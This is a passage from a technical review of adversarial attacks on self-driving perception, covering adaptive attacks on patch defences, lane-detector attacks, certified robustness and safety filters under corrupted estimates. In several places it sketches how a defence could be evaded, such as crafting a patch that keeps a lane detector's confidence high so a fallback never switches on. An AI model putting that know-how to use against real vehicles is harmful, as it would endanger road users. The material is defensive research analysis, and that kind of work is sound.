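If T is random, the attacker averages over many random versions of it, much as expectation over transformation averages over views. If the defence raises an alarm when a suspicion score exceeds a threshold, the attacker adds a penalty for high scores. Researchers call attacks tailored to a defence in this way adaptive attacks. A test without them shows only that the defence stops attackers who are unaware of it.

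Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. SAC and LGS were easy to bypass. LGS smooths areas where brightness changes abruptly, so the attacker could evade it by making a smoother patch. PAD resisted the attacks well, and DIFFender, which uses a randomised image generator, was less affected than NutNet.

The researchers attribute PAD's resistance to its large and complex segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to use, and DIFFender's resistance to its randomness. Both properties make an effective patch hard to find, but they don't rule one out. An attacker might still estimate the gradient from repeated queries, or average over more random samples.

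The case for Zmask and Jedi is stronger because they detect properties that patches seem to need, such as unusually strong activity inside the network, so a patch that avoids detection should also be weaker. However, they were among the least effective defences against ordinary patches, with average scores of 56.7 and 58.9.

The adaptive test for an adversarially trained network is to attack it again after training has finished. *IPG* does this, as do Cheng and colleagues. *UV-Attack* and *SABER* instead reuse attacks made on other networks, so their results probably understate what a well-informed attacker could do.

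### Lane detectors

Sato and colleagues left adversarial training of lane detectors to future work in 2020, and a search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no results for it. In the closest evidence, *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied natural illusions instead of attacks. It used the CARLA simulator to create shadows, reflections, tyre marks and other features that a detector may confuse with lane lines. These reduced the accuracy of five kinds of lane detector by an average of 5.4 percentage points, and shadows alone reduced it by 7.4 points.

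The researchers then trained two of the detectors on images perturbed by projected gradient descent. This lowered accuracy on the illusions by 1.45% compared with ordinary training, so robustness to small pixel changes evidently does not carry over to shadows that look like paint. The researchers' own method, which mixed in image regions that had misled the detector, raised accuracy by 3.76%. They did not test the trained detectors against adversarial patches.

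An older proposal is to check the lane detector's output without changing the detector. In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) cut out a narrow strip of the image along each detected lane line, straighten it, and pass it to a small neural network that classifies the line as real or fake. The check adds about 10% to the processing time. They also used adversarial training on the small network, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole lane detector.

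The tests covered attackers who knew about the check and attackers who did not. The table shows the percentage of fake lines that the check accepted for each limit on how many real lines it could reject.

| Real lines rejected | Pixel attack, unaware | Pixel attack, aware | Road patch, aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% |

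At the strictest limit on false alarms, attackers who knew about the defence succeeded three times as often as those who didn't. Allowing a 5% false alarm rate looks much safer, but at 20 frames a second the check would reject each real line about once a second. The car would then need a way to continue without that line, and the check does not supply a corrected one.

The aware attacker was also weaker than it could have been. It first fooled the lane detector and then altered the strip to fool the check, and the second change might undo part of the first. Attacking both networks at once might work better. The simulated road patches were only about 3 feet (0.9 metres) square, far smaller than a Dirty Road Patch, and could not reshape the whole lane.

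The check may also fail to reject fake lines that someone has painted or taped to the road. Xu and colleagues created fake lines for training by drawing curves that start on a real line and drift away from it, so most of these strips should contain bare road. A painted or taped line would look more like a real one, and they did not test such lines.

### Does the car stay in its lane?

A defence that improves a lane detector's accuracy on individual images might not reduce lane departures. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, compared the standard accuracy scores of four lane detectors with how far a simulated car strayed from the lane centre when it followed their output. Under attack, the correlation between the two was at most 0.08 and not statistically significant.

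They proposed a different measure for single images. A simulated car takes one step using the detector's output, then follows the true lane centre, and the score is

(1/T) × max over t of |L_t − C_t|

where L_t is the car's sideways position at step t, C_t is the lane centre and T is the number of steps. This had a correlation of at least 0.38 with how far the car strayed in the full simulation. It is also cheap enough to calculate during training, so it could show whether a robust detector is improving in a way that matters for steering.

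A test on straight roads could also make a network look robust when it is only unable to follow bends. In Sato and Chen's earlier experiment, the white-box road patch pushed the simulated car at least 0.735 metres off course in 98% of scenarios with LaneATT and 78% with PolyLaneNet. A drawn line did so in 95% with LaneATT and 48% with PolyLaneNet. But PolyLaneNet tends to predict straight lines, which helps on a highway with or without an attack.

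The robust-training results for detectors and depth networks were measured on individual images, so they do not show whether training prevents collisions. Liu and colleagues found fewer safety violations in simulation after adversarial training, but their driving policies received numbers instead of camera images. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenPilot on their road illusions, and in one case tyre marks led the car into a wall, but they did not test any of the trained defences in those runs.

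Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, did test a defence in closed loop, though it changes how the car uses the network's output instead of making the network itself robust. They noticed that OpenPilot's confidence in its lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached a Dirty Road Patch. When confidence falls below a threshold, their system switches to a second network and runs it 20 times on each image, with random parts disabled. It adds the variation between the runs to the network's own estimate of its error:

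σ²_total = σ²_model + σ²_data

The system uses σ_total to set conservative limits on where the lane could be, plans a path within them, and slows the car. It can also reuse the most confident output from the last 0.35 seconds.

In a simulator at 20 metres per second, the patches pushed the original OpenPilot 0.8 to 1.2 metres off course. With the defence, the car strayed only 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane. Some of the improvement may have come from the car slowing down, since a slower car drifts less. But on recorded highway images, where the speed could not change, the defence reduced the deviation by about 67%.

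None of the attackers in these tests knew about the defence. Its planned path is

(1 − c) × cautious path + c × original path

where c is the network's confidence, and it uses this formula only when c is low. But c comes from the same network that the patch is fooling. An attacker could add a term to the patch's objective that keeps c high while the lane bends, and the defence might then never switch on. Reusing recent outputs would not help for long either, because one of the test patches was 96 metres long and the car would take almost five seconds to cross it.

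## What does certified perception guarantee?

A defence that withstands every attack its designers try may still fail against a better one. Certified robustness relies instead on a proof that the network's output stays within stated limits for every perturbation in a stated set, including those nobody has thought of yet. A certificate's value therefore depends on which perturbations the set contains and how tight the limits are.

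### Following a range of images through a network

Bound propagation passes a whole range of pixel values through the network instead of a single image. Take a toy network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
a₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = a₁ − a₂

Suppose y is the distance to an obstacle in tens of metres and both pixels have the value 0.5. Then y is 1, which means the obstacle is 10 metres away. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, so each can have any value from 0.4 to 0.6.

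The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does a₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so a₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The output can't be lower than 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 or higher than 1.2 − 0 = 1.2, which gives a certified range of 6 to 12 metres.

This range is correct but too wide. For a₁ to be 0.8, x₁ has to be 0.4, and for a₂ to be 0.2, x₁ has to be 0.6. No image meets both conditions, and the lowest distance an attacker can produce is 8 metres. In a deep network, this kind of excess width builds up from layer to layer.

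CROWN, a method from 2018, reduces the slack by writing each neuron's bounds in terms of the original pixels. The obstacle is the kink in a₂, which is flat below zero and rises above it. CROWN encloses the kink between two straight lines:

0 ≤ a₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1

Putting the upper line into the formula for y gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1

The right-hand side is lowest when both pixels are 0.4, where it equals 0.7. The certified range is now 7 to 12 metres.

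Splitting the problem into two cases removes the last metre of slack. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is 2x₂, and otherwise it is x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can fall below 0.8. Many verification tools split cases in this way, but every neuron that might be on either side of its kink can double the number of cases. An annual competition compares the speed and scale of the tools on standard hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round.

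CROWN without splitting takes much less computation, since its running time grows only polynomially with the number of layers and neurons per layer. Rober and colleagues ran it while their simulated aircraft was moving. Each step, including the safety filter's calculation, took about 0.032 seconds, fast enough for a camera that records 20 frames a second. But their images had only 128 pixels, and even a 640-by-480 image has 2,400 times as many.

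### Training for tighter bounds

Adversarial training uses the worst perturbation that an attack happens to find, so it can underestimate the worst possible loss. Certified training uses an upper bound instead:

minimise over θ: E[ L_upper(θ, x, ε, y) ]

L_upper is the largest loss consistent with the bounds on the network's output. If training makes L_upper small, the true worst-case loss must be small too.

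Part of the improvement can come from making the network easier to analyse. Suppose that the correct output of the toy network is 1 and that the loss is the absolute error. Interval bounds then give a worst-case error of 0.4, or 4 metres. Suppose training changes the second neuron to

a₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.3)

This neuron is zero for every permitted image, so the interval range shrinks to between 8 and 12 metres and the certified error falls to 2 metres. The true worst-case error was already 2 metres before the change. However, the neuron no longer responds to pixel differences smaller than 0.3, which may matter in other images. This is one reason certified training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

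### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer analysis, so it works with a network of any design. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and lets the network classify each copy. The most common answer becomes the output. If p_A is the probability of that answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up, no perturbation smaller than

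R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. R is an L2 radius, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so the votes can't change abruptly. A perturbation of L2 size r can move Φ⁻¹(p) for any class by at most r/σ. The leading class's value can fall by that much while the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2r/σ and can't reach zero until r equals the certified radius R. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

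Distances and box positions have no classes to vote for. Averaging the outputs is possible, but a few extreme values could move the average a long way, and the proof has to allow for them. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, take the median instead. They prove that a perturbation of L2 size up to ε leaves the median between two percentiles of the outputs for the original image's noisy copies:

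lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ)  upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

With their values, ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Suppose a network estimates distances between 0 and 200 metres, and its estimates for the noisy copies of one image average 50 metres. If 85% of them lie between 48 and 53 metres, with 7.5% on each side, the median under attack must lie between 48 and 53 metres. The average under attack is guaranteed only to lie between about 3 and 156 metres.

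Chiang and colleagues applied median smoothing to the YOLOv3 object detector. Because the number and order of the boxes can change from one noisy copy to the next, they sorted and grouped the boxes before taking the median of each coordinate. They counted a detection as certified only if its class could not change and the area shared by the worst possible box and the true box was still at least half their combined area.

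The detector's average precision without an attack fell from 48.7% to 32.0%, and its certified average precision was only 4.2%. A certified score can be low because the proof is loose as well as because the network is weak. This detector may be more robust than its certified score suggests, since a real attack within the same bound reduced the share of objects found by just 1.1%.

Smoothing is also slow. Chiang and colleagues ran the detector on 2,000 noisy copies of each image, and *LipSSD* notes that such methods are hard to deploy where detection has to be quick. Because the percentiles come from a random sample, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. Chiang and colleagues set the confidence of each bound at 99.999%, which allows one failure in 100,000, and a camera at 20 frames a second records 72,000 frames an hour.

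### Why a patch falls outside these bounds

A radius of 0.58 is very small for an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, three for each pixel. A perturbation of L2 size 0.58, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.0015 of its range, which is less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

A patch over 2% of this image contains about 3,000 values. If it changes each of them by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, its L2 size is

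√(3,000 × 0.5²) ≈ 27

This is 47 times the certified radius. At this strength, the certificate covers only a patch that alters a single colour value of one pixel.

More noise would not solve the problem. Reaching a radius of 27 with the same voting probabilities would require a σ of about 12. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise of that size would leave nothing of the picture.

A limit on the change to each pixel has the same problem. For the limit to cover the patch, ε must be 0.5 for every pixel in the image, which is enough to turn any photograph a uniform grey. A network certified at that limit would have to give every photograph the same answer as the grey image, so it could give only one answer.

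### Covering up the patch

A certificate against patches must cover a different set of perturbations, which includes any change to the pixels in one region of limited size. Researchers first tried interval bounds for this too, but the method did not scale well. *PatchCleanser* (2021) instead masks parts of the image and compares the network's predictions, which works with any image classifier.

At least one mask must hide the whole patch, wherever the patch is. For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed s pixels apart, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the minimum mask width as p + s − 1. If the patch is 32 pixels wide and the masks are 33 pixels apart, each mask must be 64 pixels wide. A 224-pixel image then needs six mask positions along each side, or 36 masks in total.

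The method first classifies the image under each mask separately. If all the answers agree, the method outputs that answer. If one mask produces a different answer, the method keeps that mask in place and adds each of the others in turn. If the different answer stays the same with every added mask, the method outputs it.

Suppose the network recognises a clean image of a stop sign under every possible pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the masks hides the patch completely, so under that mask the patched image is identical to the clean one. The network therefore outputs "stop sign" whichever second mask is added, and the defence accepts that answer. If another mask leaves the patch visible and the network outputs "speed limit", adding the covering mask changes the output back to "stop sign", so the defence rejects "speed limit". This reasoning holds for every pattern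 an attacker could print on the patch.

To certify an image, an engineer has to classify it under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this takes 666 classifications, including those with a single mask. The certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that pass with the correct label. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that this share is a lower bound on the accuracy under any patch attack in the set.

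*PatchCleanser* reports 83.9% ordinary accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against a patch covering 2% of the image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later tested *PatchCURE*, a faster successor, and found 81.4% ordinary accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy against a 32-pixel patch. Both results are far better than noise-based certificates could give for such a large change.

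These results are less reassuring for a driving system. ImageNet photographs usually have one main subject that fills much of the frame, while a stop sign 40 metres away could disappear behind a single 64-pixel mask. The network would then fail the check even without an attacker. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels, which is closer to a street scene, but the labels do not show where the objects are.

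The patch size that a certificate assumes may also be too small. For a camera 1.2 metres above the road, with a 4:3 image and a focal length equal to the image's width, a Dirty Road Patch 5.4 metres wide and 36 metres long covers about 4% of the image when its near edge is 10 metres away. At 5 metres, it covers about 17%. Hiding that much road would also hide the lane lines the car needs. A certificate for one patch also does not cover two. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, *PatchCURE* could not certify any of the 224-pixel images against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

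### Certifying the image that the car receives

Certified accuracy is measured on a set of clean test images. A car on the road processes a single image that may already contain a patch, and ideally its software could determine whether the answer for that image is guaranteed.

The *MRCert* paper proves that earlier masking methods can't certify the right label during a successful attack, which is when certification is needed. Without the true label, these methods have to check whether the network's answers for the masked images match its answer for the unmasked one. If a patch has changed the unmasked answer from "stop sign" to "speed limit", the mask that hides the patch changes it back to "stop sign". The check then fails, although the methods can still recover the right label.

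*MRCert* uses up to four masks at once. It first tests whether the image behaves like a clean one. It then tests whether hiding one region makes the predictions under all further masks agree, and if so, it can return the recovered label with a certificate. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with real patches. Among the images that fooled the unprotected network, *MRCert* correctly recovered and certified 35.1% with patches 16 pixels wide and 24.8% with patches 32 pixels wide. *PatchCURE* certified none, although its recovered labels were correct more often overall (62.2% against 49.0% for the larger patch).

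The extra checks make the requirement stricter, so certified accuracy on clean images falls from 53.4% with *PatchCURE* to 39.5% with *MRCert*. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

A certificate of this kind also assumes that the network would have been right without the patch. If the network classifies a clean photograph of a blocked crossing as "clear" under every combination of masks, the certificate is valid but the car is still in danger. Engineers can exclude such cases from a test set because they know the true labels, but they don't have those labels on the road.

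In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee a warning instead of a label, and they extend the guarantee to images that the network misclassifies even without a patch. This requires less of the network, but a car still needs a safe response to the warning.

### Finding at least part of an object

For object detection, *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image with 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blacking out a different side each time, which makes 120 masked images in total. If a line misses the patch, one of its two masks covers the patch completely, so the method doesn't require knowing the patch's size or shape in advance.

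The same object may then appear in dozens of masked images, often only in part. *ObjectSeeker* discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the full image, and merges the boxes that remain. The attacker might have created the full-image box, so the proof has to allow for the worst box that could replace a good one. Suppose the detector draws a box over the left half of a car in a masked image. Any box that replaces it must contain more than 60% of that half, and therefore more than 30% of the car.

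The table shows the share of objects that the method provably detects despite a square patch covering 1% of the image. Each range covers two detectors. Without an attack, they found 80% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 60% of those in MS-COCO.

| Position of the patch | PASCAL VOC | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 59–68% | 35–42% |
| Close to the object | 47–55% | 25–29% |
| On the object | 18–23% | 12–16% |

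The bottom row matters most for driving, because the attacker usually puts the patch on the stop sign, the T-shirt or the back of the car. Masking doesn't work against a poster that covers the whole sign, since removing the poster also removes the sign. Two patches are also harder to defend against than one. In a test on 200 PASCAL VOC images, splitting the same area between two patches left only 5.1% of objects certified when the patches could be on the object.

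The guarantee behind these figures is also weak. Xiang and colleagues count an object as detected if a box of the right class covers any part of it. That may be enough for a rule such as "brake if there is a pedestrian ahead", but many single-camera systems estimate distance from the height of the box. If the certified box covers only the top half of a car 25 metres away, such a system estimates the distance as 50 metres. When Xiang and colleagues required the box to cover more of the object, certified detection fell sharply for patches on the object.

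*ObjectSeeker* protects only against attacks that hide objects. A patch can still make the detector report an obstacle that is not there, because the method keeps the boxes detected in the full image. It is otherwise the most practical of these certificates. Average precision on ordinary images falls by only about one percentage point, and processing each image takes 40 milliseconds with eight graphics cards and other optimisations.

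### How precise is a certified position?

A safety filter needs numerical inputs, and a guarantee on a position is useful only if the guaranteed range is narrow. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) study how this requirement affects a proof. Their network finds 23 points on a parked aircraft, and a second program uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and angle relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes colour images of 64 by 64 pixels.

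The perturbations are pictures of people and vehicles pasted into the scene. The proof covers the original image, the altered images, and every blend of them. Earlier work checked each of the 23 points separately, while Luo and Liu check them together, because a small error in one point may be harmless if the others are accurate. The table shows the results with one pasted object overlapping the aircraft.

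| Permitted error in angle | Permitted error in position | Certified | Passed 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4 m sideways and vertically, 20 m in depth | 95.4% | 100% |
| 5° | 2 m and 10 m | 93.3% | 100% |
| 2° | 0.8 m and 4 m | 64.2% | 96.3% |
| 1° | 0.4 m and 2 m | 6.2% | 76.3% |

The true share of robust images is between the last two columns, since the proof can fail to certify robust images and random tests can miss failures. At the strictest setting the two columns differ by 70 percentage points, so most of the uncertainty comes from the method of proof. The earlier method certified half of the images at the loosest setting and none at the others.

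A car with 0.9 metres to spare on either side could not use a guarantee that the position error is within 4 metres. The loosest setting it could use would be 0.8 metres, where the certified share falls to 64%. The average proof took between 24 and 44 seconds per image on a large server. When the proof had to cover blends with four overlapping objects, it took almost four minutes at the loosest setting and succeeded for 52% of the images. The proof itself applies only to the 23 points, and Luo and Liu approximate when they convert the permitted position error into permitted errors for those points.

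The guarantee also covers far fewer perturbations than an attacker can use. Blending an empty scene with a scene containing a worker produces a half-transparent worker in the same place, but not a worker one pixel to the left or a printed pattern in colours that none of the original pictures contain.

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use a neural network, so its guarantee doesn't depend on a network being right. The method starts from an object of known shape, such as a runway marking. It divides the possible camera positions and angles into boxes and calculates in advance which pixels the object could occupy for each box. When an image arrives, the method discards every box that could not have produced it and narrows down the rest. The result is a set certified to contain the true position, whereas a robustness certificate only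 shows that the output would not change much.

The method was tested on simulated runway images of 200 by 200 pixels and on 138 real images of 640 by 480 pixels, taken with a camera that records changes in brightness. The true position was inside the certified set every time. Processing each image took 2 to 3.4 seconds on a laptop-class processor, and a car at 20 metres per second travels at least 40 metres in that time.

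Volume alone does not show whether a certified distance is precise enough. The certified sets have an average volume as low as 0.16% of all possible positions and angles for one of the runway markings. But the sets have six dimensions, so if the method narrowed each dimension equally, they would still span 34% of the range in every one, or about 100 metres of the 300-metre range of distances. The real sets are not that regular, and they are tighter close to the runway.

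The proof allows up to 1% of the pixels in the real images to be wrong, as long as the edges of the object remain visible. A patch across an edge can break that condition. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could manipulate the object itself. A copy of a sign at 80% of the normal size, placed 8 metres away, looks the same as a real sign at 10 metres, so the method would certify the wrong distance.

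### From one frame to a whole drive

All of these certificates apply to single images, but a car acts on a sequence. Apollo's tracker, for example, needs four detections in a row before it registers an object. If each frame independently had a 53% chance of being certified, only 8% of four-frame sequences would be certified throughout, but consecutive frames are not independent. A sign might be certified in every frame from 10 metres away and in none from 30 metres, which would be too late for a car that needs 20 metres to stop. The published percentages are for separate photographs, so they don't measure whether certification comes early enough. A more useful figure would be the share of approaches on which the certificate holds continuously from some point before the car has to brake.

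Certifying frame by frame is stricter than necessary for a printed patch. It assumes the attacker can choose the worst possible pattern for each frame, as a vehicle with a screen might try to do. A printed patch has the same pattern in every frame, so a proof for the whole sequence could succeed where some single-frame proofs fail. That proof would have to cover the views the camera records after the car starts to drift, which depend on the controller as well as the network.

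Rober and colleagues come closest to connecting the certificate to the vehicle's movement. They use CROWN to compute the range of outputs that the network could have produced without the attack, then widen that range by an allowance for the network's ordinary errors. They assume that an engineer has established this allowance by calibration, and the final guarantee depends on it as much as on the proof.

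The width of the certified range also varies along the runway, because the network is more sensitive to some images than to others. For about 3 metres of the simulated run, the range of possible positions extended beyond the runway, although the aircraft was still on it. A filter can't determine from such a range whether the aircraft is safe, but it must still choose an action.

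## Can a safety filter tolerate a corrupted estimate?

A safety filter can work without an exact estimate of the vehicle's state. If the true state lies somewhere in a known set, the filter can look for an action that is safe for every state in that set, and therefore safe for the vehicle. But if the set is large, the filter may intervene when nothing is wrong, or there may be no single action that is safe for every state.

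### Braking for the nearest possible obstacle

In the earlier braking example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards an obstacle that is 22 metres away but appears to be 27 metres away. The filter accepts braking of 3.5 m/s² when the car needs 5.5. Suppose an engineer has established that the distance is never wrong by more than ε = 5 metres. The filter can then subtract 5 metres from every estimate and require

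b ≥ a(1 − (ĥ − ε)/v)

where ĥ is the safety margin calculated from the estimated distance. This gives 5.5 m/s², exactly what the true distance calls for.

The filter subtracts its 5-metre error allowance from the estimated distance even when the estimate is right. A car travelling at 15 m/s would have to start braking about 41 metres from the obstacle instead of 36, and would stop 7 metres short of it instead of 2. The attack by Zhou and colleagues on OpenPilot produced errors of about 15 metres, and a car that allowed for those would have to stop 17 metres short of every obstacle. In slow traffic, other cars would keep moving into that gap, and each one would make the filter brake again.

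*Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a less cautious approach. Its margin depends on the estimated spread of the errors, which can vary with the state, rather than on a fixed worst case. If distance errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre and the designer accepts a 5% risk, the formula gives a margin of 2.1 metres. This suits random noise, but a patch that adds 5 metres to the distance estimate in every frame would produce errors of five standard deviations, which are practically impossible under the noise model.

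### When the error changes which action helps

Subtracting a distance works because braking is the right response wherever the obstacle is. In general, the filter has to satisfy

A(x) + B(x)u ≥ 0 for every state x consistent with the image

where A(x) and B(x) are, as before, the parts of the barrier condition without and with the action u. There are usually infinitely many such states, so Dean and colleagues replace them with one stricter condition at the estimate x̂. If A changes by at most L_A for each unit of state error, an error of size ε can lower it by at most L_A·ε. In the same way, the change in B can lower the product B(x)u by at most L_B·ε‖u‖. The filter is therefore safe if it requires

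A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(L_A + L_B‖u‖) ≥ 0

If some action always satisfies this condition, h is a measurement-robust control barrier function. In the braking example with only the distance uncertain, L_A is 1 and L_B is 0, so the formula gives the same 5-metre margin as before.

The term L_B‖u‖ means that stronger actions need larger margins, which can leave the filter with nothing to choose. Suppose an obstacle appears 0.3 metres to the right of the car's path, but its position could be wrong by half a metre. Steering left helps if the obstacle really is on the right and makes things worse if it is on the left. Steering harder doesn't resolve the problem, because it increases the possible harm along with the possible benefit. Dean and colleagues show that a permitted action exists as long as

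ε < max( ‖B(x̂)‖/L_B, A(x̂)/L_A )

Either the effect of the action must exceed the uncertainty about that effect, or the vehicle must be safe enough to need no action.

Dean and colleagues also use this limit as an accuracy requirement for the perception model. They recommend collecting more training images in the states that tolerate less error. In their error model, the random part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nearby training examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. They point out that the filter needs an error bound at every state, while machine-learning theory usually concerns the average error.

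The test used a simulated Segway and a model trained on 800 camera images to estimate its position and pitch. A standard filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter, which assumed an error of at most ε = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above that limit, so the guarantee did not strictly cover that run.

The theory treats the image as a fixed function of the state. A patch changes the image without changing the state, so ordinary test images cannot be used to find a value of ε that covers an attack.

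### Margins that need no error bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, avoid putting ε into the filter at all. They treat a state error as an error in the action, because the vehicle carries out the action chosen for x̂ instead of the one it would have chosen for x. Their robust control barrier function can use the condition

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u ≥ γ₁‖B(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖B(x̂)‖²

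where the designer chooses the constants γ₁ and γ₂. In the braking example this becomes

b ≥ a(1 − ĥ/v) + γ₁ + γ₂v/a

so the car brakes harder than the estimate requires, by at least γ₁.

If the state error never changes the chosen action by more than γ₁, the vehicle stays in the original safe set. If the change can reach some larger value Δ, the vehicle stays in an expanded set, which for α(h) = h is

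h ≥ −(Δ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂)

Whether the expanded set is safe enough depends on which states lie just outside the original set. With γ₁ = 2, γ₂ = 0.5 and Δ = 4 m/s², the car might use up its 2-metre buffer. With Δ = 5, the expanded set includes states in which even full braking would stop the car 2.5 metres past the front of the obstacle. The designer can build the filter without an error bound, but needs one to know which of these guarantees applies.

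A constant margin also covers distance errors of different sizes at different speeds. At 15 m/s, overestimating the distance by 5 metres makes the filter underestimate the required braking by 2 m/s², so γ₁ = 2 is just enough. At 7.5 m/s, the same overestimate makes it underestimate the braking by 4 m/s². If the error lasts and γ₂ is close to zero, the car in the example still hits the obstacle, though at about 2.8 m/s instead of 5.2 m/s.

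Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that their method works for every ordinary control barrier function if the actions have no limits. Brakes do have limits, and with γ₁ = 2 and a correct estimate of 22 metres, the filter requires at least 7.5 m/s² from brakes that can supply only 6 m/s². Very large constants can also reduce the error that the filter can tolerate, because they make the action change sharply with small changes in the estimate.

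The simulations used errors chosen to make the vehicle look safer than it was. In one, a robot had to stay in a corridor while following a winding path that partly lay outside it. A standard filter failed at an error size of only 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, the robot was safe at the same error size, but it stayed near the middle of the corridor and barely followed the path.

*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) reduces this caution by adjusting the two constants as the robot moves. The robot estimates its position from a camera and motion sensors, and the estimation software gives a 95% range for the error. At each step, the filter samples possible states within that range, calculates how much its action would differ between them, and searches for the constants that expand the safe set least. This takes about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available.

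They tested several versions on a tracked robot driving around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The table includes their measure of how long each robot deviated from its intended path.

| How the filter set its margin | Outcome | Time off path |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | Fell off the platform after 24 s | run ended early |
| Constant | Safe but cautious | 35.8 s |
| Larger near the boundary | Broke the safety limit | 26.3 s |
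| Adjusted to the current uncertainty | Safe | 16.6 s |

The version whose margin grew near the boundary was safe in simulation, where the error limits stayed constant. On the real robot, the uncertainty changed over time, and that version did not adjust to those changes.

The adjusted margin is reliable only if the reported uncertainty is accurate. A finite sample can miss the worst state, and a 95% range leaves out some errors by design. An attack could also shift the position estimate without widening the range, so the filter would keep a small margin around the wrong position.

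### Wider margins for unfamiliar measurements

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, use Dean and colleagues' condition but let ε grow when the measurement looks unlike the training data. For a single quantity, such as distance, their margin is

ε(y) = φ × Unc(y)

where Unc(y) is a score for how uncertain the network is about measurement y, and φ is the largest ratio of error to score on a set of calibration data. If the worst calibration case had an error of 0.5 metres and a score of 0.1, φ would be 5, and a strange measurement with a score of 1 would get a margin of 5 metres.

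The researchers computed the score in two ways. An ensemble trains several networks and measures how much their outputs differ. SCOD needs less computation because it uses a single network, and it measures how far a new input departs from what that network learned in training. The main test used a simulated small racing car that located obstacles with LiDAR. Its network was trained on small round obstacles and then tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each filter was tested in 1,000 runs.

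| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive, SCOD score | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive, ensemble score | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both adaptive filters prevented every collision, but the one with the ensemble score often did so by keeping the car from reaching its goal. The SCOD version performed well, but its range for the distance contained the true distance only 20.6% of the time, so the theorem behind the filter cannot explain why it had no collisions. When Yun and Azizan kept a few outliers in its calibration data, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

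In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera approached a cube in dense fog. The robot collided in 97% of runs with the standard filter and in none with the adaptive filters. It had no goal to reach, so the test does not show how much useful movement the filters prevented.

None of these measurements came from an attacker. As with the conformal shield, a patch that makes the network confidently wrong would keep Unc(y) low. To defeat the ensemble, the patch would have to push every network in it towards the same false distance, which may be feasible because AdvAD succeeded against several detectors. Yun and Azizan acknowledge that their safety results depend on the score detecting unfamiliar inputs.

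### GUARDIAN: from a pixel bound to a steering command

Rober and colleagues calculate how wrong the estimate could be instead of measuring how uncertain the network seems. GUARDIAN, their February 2026 filter, assumes the attacker has changed no pixel by more than ε. Under that assumption, the certified range described earlier, which combines CROWN bounds with an allowance for the network's ordinary errors, gives a set X of possible states that contains the true one.

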